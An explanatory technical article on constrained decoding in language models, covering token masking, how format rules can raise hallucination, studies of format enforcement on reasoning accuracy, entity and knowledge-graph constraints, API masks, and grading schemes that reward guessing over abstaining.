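### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the schema accepts only {"birth_year": N}, where N is a four-digit number, and the model has so far written {"birth_year": 19. The software chooses the next token as follows:

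1. Before the model starts writing, the software turns the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them.
2. A parser reads the text so far and finds the current state. Here, it has read two digits and expects two more.
3. The parser lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer, and the software masks the rest by setting their probabilities to zero. "7" and "74" remain, but "th" (as in "19th") and "??" do not.
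4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the model gave "74" a probability of 0.45, "7" 0.15, "th" 0.25 and "??" 0.15, the sum is 0.60, so "74" now has 0.75 and "7" has 0.25.
5. The software draws a token. If it draws "74", the number is complete, and the parser moves to a state that permits only the closing brace.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that the last step can use any sampling rule, including greedy decoding and top-k. A practical difficulty is that tokens don't line up with a grammar's symbols, since a single token may contain both a brace and a quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles this by comparing the model's vocabulary with the grammar in advance, which makes it quick to find the valid tokens at each step.

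The sum in the fourth step, 0.60, is the feasible mass, the probability that the model gave to permitted tokens before the software removed the others. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how much the mask distorts the model's distribution. If the feasible mass is α, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log(1/α). This is about 0.5 when α is 0.60. When α is 0.01, it is about 4.6, and every permitted token becomes 100 times as likely as before.

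The feasible mass is often low at the start of an answer, because a chatbot that would naturally begin with "Ok" has to begin with a brace. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that has room only for the answer. With constrained decoding, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When it could write a free draft first, it correctly answered 14. The opening brace puts the model in a context where it is less likely to continue well, and this schema also leaves no room for working.

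### How a schema can turn "unknown" into a year

Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of a little-known person. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6 and divides the other 0.4 equally among 40 years, one of which is correct, so each year has a probability of 0.01. If the schema accepts only a four-digit year, the software masks "unknown", which leaves a feasible mass of 0.4 and raises each year's probability to 0.01/0.4, or 0.025.

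The table shows what would happen, on average, with 1,000 such questions.

| Output | No schema | Year required |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 600 | 0 |
| Correct year | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong year | 390 | 975 |

With the schema, every answer has the right form and more answers are correct, but the hallucination rate rises from 39% to 97.5%. With greedy decoding, the increase would be even larger, from 0% to 97.5%. The model would always answer "unknown" without the schema, because that answer's probability of 0.6 is far above any year's, but the schema would force it to name a year every time.

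The schema allows fewer answers but raises the entropy from about 3.1 bits to 5.3, because it removes the answer to which the model had assigned most of its probability. A schema that also accepted "unknown" would avoid this.

The effect would differ if the model had put the 0.6 on sentences such as "She was born in 1974". Masking those sentences would remove wording that the program couldn't read, but no admission of ignorance. Whether a format rule makes answers more truthful therefore depends on what the user would have learned from the blocked strings.

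### Masking tokens is not the same as choosing among valid answers

Masking can also change which valid answer the model favors. Suppose a schema accepts only birthplaces in Europe, and the model gives San Francisco a probability of 0.59, San Marino 0.01 and Vienna 0.40. Conditioning on the schema would drop San Francisco and rescale the other two, giving Vienna about 98%. It keeps the relative probabilities of all the valid answers.

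But the software works one token at a time. "San" can begin a valid answer, so it keeps its probability of 0.60. Once the software has drawn "San", it permits only "Marino", so San Marino ends up with a probability of 0.60, although the model itself gave Vienna 40 times the probability of San Marino.

In general, masking gives a valid answer y with n tokens the probability

p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

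where p(y) is the model's original probability and the α's are the feasible masses along the way. Conditioning divides every valid answer by the same number, the total probability of all valid answers. With masking, the divisor varies, so the largest boost goes to answers whose opening words usually lead somewhere invalid.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all draws begin with 0 and the grammar then permits only zeros.

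Rejection sampling is a simple way to get the correct distribution. It draws complete answers without a mask and throws away the invalid ones. In the birthplace example, this would take about 2.4 draws on average. But if only one answer in a million is valid, it would take about a million, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guaranteed limit. The alternative is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that an unrestricted continuation from there would be valid. For "San", that chance is 1 in 60, which brings its probability back down to 0.01. Calculating these chances exactly is impractical for real models, so a method called ASAp estimates them from the dead ends it found in earlier samples.

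Better sampling of this kind would not help with the unknown birth year. All 40 years are valid and equally likely, so conditioning also gives each a probability of 0.025. The falsehoods come from the rule itself, so even a perfect sampler would produce them.

### Valid answers that are wrong

A structural error breaks the schema, for example by giving a price as text instead of a number. A semantic error has the right form but the wrong content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks that included copying details from a receipt and choosing which functions a program should call.

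Without constraints, 79–100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema. Constrained decoding raised this to 100% for all five models. Content accuracy also improved, from 77–100% to 94–100% with XGrammar, the better of the two programs that Chavan tested. But part of this gain came from correcting the format of answers. On the receipt task, two models scored zero for content because they wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", and scored 100% once the software permitted only numbers.

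Constrained decoding didn't correct misinterpreted requests. One task required both a web search and an email, but the smallest model produced only the search action, with or without constraints. The schema accepted a list with one action, so the output was valid. Another small model produced both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". With only 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's score by about 7 percentage points, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

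In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a less favorable trade-off. He tested three models with 0.5 billion to 1.7 billion parameters on short puzzles, such as working out how many balls are left in a box. The prompt asked for JSON without enforcement in one condition, while in the other the software enforced a schema with room only for the answer. The table converts his results to outcomes per 1,000 questions.

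| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 120 | 110 |
| Valid but wrong | 495 | 889 |
| Invalid | 385 | 0 |
| Correct in any form | 197 | 110 |

Enforcing the schema slightly reduced the number of answers that were both correct and usable. It eliminated 385 visible failures but added 394 wrong answers that a program would accept. A program can detect an invalid answer and ask again, but it gets no warning when a valid answer is wrong. The loss was largest in arithmetic, where the share of correct answers in any form fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, probably because the schema left no room for intermediate steps.

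The results varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the schema because it was bad at producing JSON without one. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a slightly larger model that Ray tested separately, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into JSON. All the outputs were valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but enforcing it reduced the share with correct details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the mistakes were wrong durations. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

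Masking invalid tokens can't fully explain this result, because a mask that blocks only invalid output should hardly change the answers of a model whose unconstrained output is valid in all 200 trials. Something else must have differed between the conditions. For example, the decoder may have required a particular field order or spacing style, while the validity check accepted several. Ray warns that results depend on the software, and SmolLM2's accuracy changed when he switched constrained-decoding programs. The calendar result is a good reason to test a system's answers as well as their format, but it is weak evidence that masks generally make answers less accurate.

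### Does enforcing a format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute by comparing three ways of getting formatted answers. One used a JSON mode that enforced the format, another only asked for the format in the prompt, and the third let the model answer freely and then converted the answer. Stricter formats tended to hurt reasoning, whereas converting a free answer gave nearly the same accuracy as leaving it unconverted. But JSON mode sometimes helped with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved considerably on a medical diagnosis dataset, perhaps because the format limited it to the available options.

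These comparisons changed several things at once. Asking for JSON changes the prompt and may leave the model less room for working. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, therefore kept the prompt the same and turned the mask on and off. They tested six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems, in four formats. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% with free answers to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 55.7% when the mask also enforced it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

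The mask did reduce accuracy in some cases. Qwen3-32B lost about 7 percentage points on mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON, and about 13 when the software enforced it. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another data format. Its output was valid, but the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The model didn't have this problem with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output concentrated on that format.

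Three of the four commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, attributes this to how close a model is to its limits. He asked for the same analysis in prose or in a detailed JSON layout, without enforcing either. The table shows accuracy on difficult competition mathematics.

| Model | Brief prompt, free answer | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
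|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose column shows that a longer prompt accounts for only part of the loss. Haiku often ran out of space before finishing its JSON, which explains much of its decline, but GPT-4o-mini still lost accuracy with four times the space. On harder problems, even the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of seven correct answers out of 133. "Capacity" is an imprecise explanation, since Haiku was almost as accurate as Sonnet when answering freely but did far worse with JSON.

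Reddy and colleagues tested six models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, while enforcing it with a mask, which blocks tokens that would make the output invalid, lowered it by a further 9 to 28. They attribute the loss to low feasible mass, meaning that the model gives little probability to the tokens the mask allows. The mask then pushes the model towards text that is easy to keep valid instead of text that solves the problem, they argue.

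In *Constrained Decoding*, a reply from October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue that the mask is harmless when the comparison is fair. They prove that if the right answer satisfies the rule, and the model has already written the same reasoning, masking can't make the right answer less likely. The proof uses Reddy and colleagues' formula for whole answers, which divides by the feasible masses. Each mass is at most 1, so the division can't lower the probability of a valid answer. As Reddy and colleagues emphasize, it does raise the probabilities of some valid answers more than others.

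The theorem concerns accuracy and places no limit on hallucination. In the birth-year example, the correct year rises from 1% to 2.5%, just as the theorem requires, while the wrong years together rise from 39% to 97.5%. The theorem also counts a right answer in an invalid form as wrong. This scoring choice explains much of the disagreement, as Reddy and colleagues' own figures for the competition problems show:

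| Model size | Free answer | JSON requested: correct in any form | JSON requested: correct and valid | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

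The two middle columns come from separate experiments, so the prompts may differ slightly. Enforcing JSON looks very harmful if correct answers in the wrong form count as correct. If only valid answers count, it makes almost no difference or helps a little, as Nguyen and colleagues would predict. The first comparison is relevant when a person reads the answers, and the second when the reader is a program that can't read invalid JSON.

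In the October reply's experiments, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 0% on a set of school mathematics problems without constraints and 86.7% when the software enforced JSON. Almost none of its unconstrained answers passed the strict format check, which rejected even valid JSON inside the markers that chatbots often put around code. The higher score shows that masks are good at enforcing formats, but it is not evidence that the model became better at mathematics.

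The headline gain of 17.4 percentage points comes from a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an accuracy of 53.6% when the software enforced only the format, and 71.0% when it also required exactly four letters. In one typical case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the length rule made it write "oyaa".

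Nguyen and colleagues call this a validity constraint, because it uses knowledge about what a right answer looks like. Such knowledge can make answers more accurate without reducing hallucination. Suppose we know the decade of the unknown birth year, and the schema accepts only those ten years. The model is now right 10% of the time instead of 1%, but it is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 39% when it could answer "unknown".

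The main experiments differ in what they vary and how they score answers:

| Study | What changes | Correct answer in an invalid form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The request, then the mask | Counts as correct | Most of the loss comes from the request |
| Fan | Prose or JSON, with no mask | Counts as correct | The loss depends heavily on the model |
| Reddy and colleagues | The request, then the mask | Counts as correct in the test that blames the mask | The mask causes most of the loss |
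| Nguyen and colleagues | The mask, with the same prompt and format | Counts as wrong | The mask does no harm and often helps |

The first and third studies both accept correct answers in any form, so that scoring rule can't explain why they disagree about the mask. However, they used different models and different methods of checking mathematical answers. Lee and colleagues used another language model to check answers because they found that a simple program missed correct ones written in different notation, which made formats look more harmful than they were. A similar problem may have inflated the losses that Reddy and colleagues measured.

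### Writing freely first

All four groups found that models do better when they reason in free text and produce the required format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy was significantly better than when it did both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons, and worse in two. In Fan's tests, the same approach recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

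Reddy and colleagues' version puts the free draft in the prompt and then applies the mask. The draft raises the feasible mass by making the required tokens more likely. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 on average, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. Some of the benefit comes from the extra tokens used for the draft. When both methods used the same total number of tokens on the competition problems, drafting first was still better for the three models tested, but by only 3 to 9 percentage points.

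The second step mostly copies the draft, including its mistakes. In the four models Reddy and colleagues checked for this, it corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts and made between 16% and 27% of correct ones wrong. A draft also wouldn't solve the problem of the unknown birth year. Even if the model wrote "I don't know when she was born" in its draft, a schema that accepts only years would still force it to give one.

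### Self-correction and the names of fields

A schema can also restrict how a model describes its own mistakes. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B retry questions it had got wrong, after either writing free comments on its errors or choosing one of five categories, such as "hallucination" or "formatting mismatch". The categories were meant to stop the model from inventing justifications for its earlier errors, but accuracy on 100 questions was 38% with them and 50% with free comments. The difference was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.059).

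The model diagnosed a formatting error in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 cases it gave the same diagnosis in every attempt. The mask limited it to the listed categories but couldn't ensure that its choice was correct. Some of the formatting diagnoses may have been reasonable, because Zhou reports that the checking system rejected answers for small differences in form. But they did little to help the model find errors of fact or logic.

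Even the name of a field can affect the answer, because the software forces the model to write the name and the model then continues from that text. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) renamed the field "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" and kept the prompt, the order of the fields and the permitted values the same.

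On school mathematics problems, changing only the enforced name to the longer one raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt also used the longer name, the Llama model's accuracy rose to 68.5%, so the drop may have come from a mismatch between the prompt and the enforced schema. On harder competition problems, changing only the enforced name made no clear difference for five of the seven models and lowered accuracy for the other two. Developers can't assume that two schemas will produce equally accurate answers just because they permit the same values.

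## Can answers be confined to things known to exist?

A schema for a birthplace might accept any string of letters, including the name of an invented town. To block invented towns, a developer has to restrict the content of the answer as well as its form, usually by supplying a list of permitted items. The software enforces the list with the same token masks that enforce a grammar. Wu and colleagues' theorem about restricting the set of possible facts assumes prior knowledge of this kind, and a list is one practical way to provide it.

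How much a list helps depends on what is in it. A list of valid dates doesn't rule out any wrong birthdays, because all 365 dates exist. Ruling them out would require a list that pairs each person with their birthday, which would already contain the answer.

### A tree of permitted names

In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) trained a model called GENRE to name the Wikipedia article that matches a passage or question. Wikipedia had about 6 million articles, too many to score one by one, so they stored the titles in a prefix tree. Each node is a token, and its branches lead to the tokens that can come next in at least one title.

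Suppose the tree contains only "Leonardo da Vinci", "Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Mona Lisa", and each word is one token. A model that would otherwise invent a painter called "Leonardo da Salzburg" proceeds as follows:

1. The tree permits "Leonardo" and "Mona", and the model picks "Leonardo".
2. After "Leonardo", the tree permits "da" and "DiCaprio", and the model picks "da".
3. After "Leonardo da", the tree permits only "Vinci". The software sets the probability of "Salzburg" to zero, however high it was.
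4. After "Vinci", the tree permits only the end of the answer.

The mask replaces an invented painter's name with a real one's, whether or not the passage was about that real painter. Similarly, a tree of authors' names wouldn't have prevented the false claim that Gayle Forman wrote the novel that *The Best of Me* is based on, because she is a real author.

The tree of all Wikipedia titles takes up about 600 megabytes. GENRE searches it by keeping about ten promising titles at a time, so the search time depends on how long the titles are (six tokens on average), not how many there are. GENRE also doesn't rescale the probabilities after masking. In the earlier birthplace example, San Marino would therefore keep its original score of 0.01 instead of rising to 0.60. De Cao and colleagues found that this worked better than rescaling.

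De Cao and colleagues measured the effect of the list by having the model link each name in a text to the article it refers to. The table shows the average F1 score over six datasets. F1 combines the share of the model's links that are correct with the share of the correct links that it finds.

| Permitted output | F1 |
|---|---|
| Any string | 79.6 |
| Any Wikipedia title | 85.1 |
| Titles on a shortlist for each name | 88.8 |

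The list helped, and a shorter list helped more. The wrong answers that remained were all real articles.

Adding a name to the tree requires no retraining. De Cao and colleagues tried this with 50 articles newer than the training data, and GENRE identified 33 of them. It identified all 19 in cases where the text used the exact title, but only 14 of the other 31.

### Following the links in a knowledge graph

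A list of names can't stop a model from linking two real things falsely, such as a person and the wrong town. A knowledge graph can, because it stores facts as links between things, such as "Alice, married to, Bob". Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, used one to restrict a model's reasoning:

1. The software finds the people, places or other things that the question mentions.
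2. It collects every path of one or two links that starts from them, and stores the paths as text in a prefix tree.
3. A small model, trained for this task, writes ten likely paths under the tree's mask. After each path, the software lifts the mask and the model writes a possible answer.
4. A larger model reads the ten paths and answers and writes the final answer, again without a mask.

One question was where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the mask, the model gave his place of birth as Tampa in its reasoning, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the mask, it couldn't write "Tampa" because the graph has no link giving Tampa as his place of birth, and the path led to Mobile.

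If a graph contains Ana Novak's birthday, the tree permits only that date after "date of birth". If her birthday is missing, the tree has no "date of birth" branch for her, so the model has to choose some other fact about her.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. ChatGPT alone gave at least one correct answer to 59.3% of the WebQSP questions and 34.7% of the CWQ questions. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the full system reached 92.6% and 72.7%.

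Luo and colleagues describe the result as "zero reasoning hallucination", by which they mean that every path exists in the graph. The guarantee doesn't cover the answers. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) also points out that the mask applies only to the paths.

### Why can a real path lead to a wrong answer?

A graph contains many true facts that don't answer the question. *Reward on Path* (2026) gives the example of a question about the language spoken in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. One path in the graph leads from the newspaper to the language it is written in, which gives a plausible answer but skips the region.

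A path can reach the right answer without justifying it. Luo and colleagues' system was asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. It went from Ferguson to one of his children, and from the child to another parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer was right, but the same path would fail for anyone who isn't married to their child's other parent.

Such errors are common. When Luo and colleagues used the small model's answers directly, only 58.0% were correct on WebQSP and 32.8% on CWQ, although every path was real. Letting ChatGPT choose among them raised these figures to 80.0% and 61.1%, which still left nearly four in ten final answers wrong on CWQ, the harder set.

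Models need training to choose relevant paths. When Llama 3.1 models with no training for the task wrote the paths under the same mask, the system answered only 28.3% of questions correctly with the 8-billion-parameter model and 38.5% with the 70-billion-parameter one. With a trained model of just 0.5 billion parameters, it answered 87.5% correctly. ChatGPT wrote the final answers in all three cases, and with paths from the untrained models it scored well below the 59.3% it achieved with no graph. True but irrelevant facts seem to have misled it, though differences in the prompts may also have contributed.

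Luo and colleagues also removed the mask from the full system. Accuracy fell on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ, where only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a path that existed in the graph. For these harder questions, the mask mainly corrected the stated reasoning. This may be because models can answer from memory regardless of the path they write. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring how often answers come from the graph.

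*The Role of Exploration Modules in Small Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Constrained decoding greatly reduced the number of badly formed links but barely brought the paths closer to the reference paths.

Later systems add other checks. Decoding on Graph updates the tree as the model writes, and OntGQA permits only links between compatible types of things. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, matching the question the user meant to ask is still a separate requirement.

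Luo and colleagues' system is fairly fast, taking 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 seconds for a system that looks up paths first and 16.1 seconds for one that queries the model repeatedly as it explores the graph. Building a tree for a new question takes about 0.3 seconds. But the number of paths grows quickly with their length. If each thing has 50 links, there are 2,500 paths of two links and 125,000 of three. Limiting paths to two links keeps the tree small, but the system then cannot reach answers that are three links away.

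### Web requests that match the specification

Lists are easier to get for code, because software has to define which commands it accepts. A web API, for example, lets one program request data or actions from another over the internet. Each type of request, called an endpoint, combines a web address with a method such as GET or POST and accepts certain parameters. Many providers publish these details in a machine-readable format called OpenAPI.

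In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that turns such specifications into masks. Once the model has written a method, the mask permits only addresses that accept it. The address determines the permitted parameters, and each parameter determines the permitted type of value. The mask also blocks duplicate parameters and prevents the model from ending the list until it has included all the required ones.

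They tested 24 open models, all from 2023 or 2024, on 395 tasks that covered every endpoint of four APIs, including Slack's and Google Calendar's. Without help, the models that could produce working code invented 31% of endpoints on average. The masks reduced invented addresses, methods and parameters to zero.

Accuracy also improved. Code Llama 70B wrote 30% of complete requests correctly without the mask and 50% with it. When the prompt gave the right endpoint, the mask raised its score from 42% to 72% and the average for all models from 26% to 57%.

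Half of Code Llama 70B's complete requests were still wrong, because the masks allowed real endpoints that were wrong for the task, as well as wrong values of the right type. The masks also didn't enforce rules that appear only in a specification's English descriptions, such as Google Calendar's limit of 250 entries per page. The share of code that ran also fell, from 92% to 81% for complete requests. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the masks may have distorted the models' probabilities.

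They also tried retrieval, which adds the descriptions of the five most relevant endpoints to the prompt. These included the right endpoint for 95.2% of tasks. For complete requests, retrieval cut invented endpoints by 82% and raised average accuracy to 22%, compared with 28% for masks alone. But it barely changed accuracy when the prompt already gave the endpoint, because models added optional parameters seen in the descriptions. A common one was a setting that makes Asana's responses easier for people to read.

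Combining retrieval and masks produced the best individual results. With both, DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 67% of complete requests correct, up from 17%. But when the prompt gave the endpoint, the combination was less accurate on average than masks alone.

On 28 tasks from real programs, the masks again eliminated invented endpoints, but 6 of 23 models became less accurate at writing complete requests. With so few tasks, some of these declines could be due to chance.

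The masks slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. Maninger and colleagues didn't optimize their research software for speed. They note that other programs prepare masks in advance and add almost no delay.

### Types and package names

A program can also supply its own list. In typed programming languages, each value has a type, such as text or number, which determines the operations that exist for it. In TypeScript, for example, a piece of text called "title" has a length, so "title.length" is valid, but "title.size" is not. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) used such rules to block invalid code as a model writes it. This more than halved compilation errors, and the programs worked correctly more often. But code with no type errors can still be wrong, for example if it converts a title to capitals when the user asked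 for lower case.

A developer could apply the same idea to packages by building a prefix tree from the names in a public registry. The model then couldn't write the invented package name "dotenv-vault-lite" unless someone, such as an attacker, had registered it. A registry entry shows that a package exists, but not that it is safe or does what the user needs.

### What if the right answer isn't on the list?

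Nguyen and colleagues, who defend constrained decoding, point out that a constraint reduces accuracy to zero if it excludes every correct answer and raises it to 100% if it permits only correct answers. Real lists of permitted answers fall between these extremes.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about birthplaces. It gets 700 right, gives a wrong but real town for 200, and invents a town for the other 100. A developer then restricts its answers to a list of real towns, but the list omits the correct answer to 50 of the questions the model had got right. If correct answers replace 30 of the invented ones and nothing else changes, the model now gets 680 right and 320 wrong. It no longer invents towns, but its hallucination rate has risen from 30% to 32%.

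The list also has to be correct and up to date. If a graph records the wrong birthplace, the mask prevents the model from outputting the true one, and the false one looks well supported. An outdated API specification permits endpoints that no longer exist and blocks new ones.

Open-ended prose is harder to restrict, since nobody can list every true sentence. De Cao and colleagues handle longer text by applying the tree only to the names. Given "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", their model copies the sentence and adds links to the articles on Leonardo da Vinci and the *Mona Lisa*. It can't write anything else, so it adds no new claims. A model free to write its own words between the names could still make false claims about real people and paintings.

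### Copying from a supplied text

When there is no list, a document can serve a similar purpose. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that models whose answers copied more of a supplied text tended to contradict it less. They therefore trained models to prefer answers that reuse the text's words. This training makes other words less likely but doesn't block them.

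They used 365 questions, each with a text, and generated several answers to each. Some answers copied heavily from the text and others paraphrased it. After filtering out weak answers, they had another model choose the best of the rest. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the chosen answer and added wrong answers to the other answers that copied heavily. They then trained the model to prefer the chosen answer.

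The main test, FaithEval, uses texts that are deliberately false, and counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the text.

| Model | Best competing method | Copy-Paste |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 92.6% |

These are large gains, but 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval itself. Long and colleagues tested their models on the remaining FaithEval questions, so the models had practiced on the same kind of task. A high score also means that the model readily repeats falsehoods from a text. Training raised average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7% on accurate texts from two other datasets, which is better evidence that the method makes answers more truthful.

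Long and colleagues argue that copying helps partly because it concentrates probability on the words in the text, which lowers entropy and so reduces the risk of a hallucination. But restricting a model to fewer options doesn't always lower entropy. The schema that required a birth year raised it by removing the model's most likely answer.

Lower entropy doesn't guarantee truth either. Suppose someone asks for Ana Novak's birthday and supplies a text in which the only date is her brother's birthday, 15 June. Without the text, the model gives all 365 dates equal probability, so its entropy is 8.5 bits. Restricting it to dates in the text lowers the entropy to zero, but its answer is almost certainly wrong. The entropy would fall by the same amount if the only date in the text were Ana's own birthday, and the answer would then be right.

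The paper's comparison of methods for Llama 3 8B also shows that more copying doesn't always mean higher accuracy. The two were measured with different prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

| Method | Typical share of answer copied | Accuracy on FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to follow the text | 55% | 67.1% |
| Context-DPO | 63% | 80.2% |
| Copy-Paste | 84% | 92.8% |
| CoCoLex | 99% | 69.2% |
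| ParamMute | 100% | 68.5% |

CoCoLex copied long passages without selecting the relevant parts, while ParamMute's typical answer was four tokens long. When Long and colleagues stopped adding correct and wrong answers to the training examples, accuracy often fell almost to the level of the original model. Removing the heavily copied examples reduced accuracy too. Copying therefore helped, but the model also needed to learn which answer to give.

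Copying works best when the text states the answer clearly. On medical questions that experts found easy to answer from the text, Copy-Paste raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions that experts at first disagreed about, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Long and colleagues suggest that these texts may contain no passage that settles the question, so the model has nothing useful to copy.

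## What changes when the model may answer "I don't know"?

A list of permitted answers can block true statements along with false ones. "I don't know" carries less risk because it makes no claim about the world. Language models already give the phrase some probability, so developers only have to make it more likely when it is the right response.

A model may spread its probability equally over all 365 dates when asked for a stranger's birthday. If further training moves 90% of that probability to "I don't know", the model hallucinates on only about 10% of such questions, even though it hasn't learned anyone's birthday. No sampling rule or list of valid dates could achieve this reduction.

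The hard part is to move probability only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong.

### Why does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better however small p is. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays earns about one point for every 365 guesses and loses no points for its false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

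They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests help hallucination persist after pretraining. This is plausible, but a proof about the best way to take a test doesn't show how much of real models' guessing comes from tests.

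They propose to penalize errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is greater than zero only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for an error (L) | Average score for a guess with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
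| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first version of the paper misprints the second penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above two-thirds confidence. Artificial Analysis' net score corresponds to t = 0.5.

Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues use this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. They recommend stating the rule in the question itself, so that a model can adapt to the stakes. For example, a wrong expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They acknowledge that the proposal is limited because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident its answer needs to be.

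### How many right answers does caution cost?

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. It ranks higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

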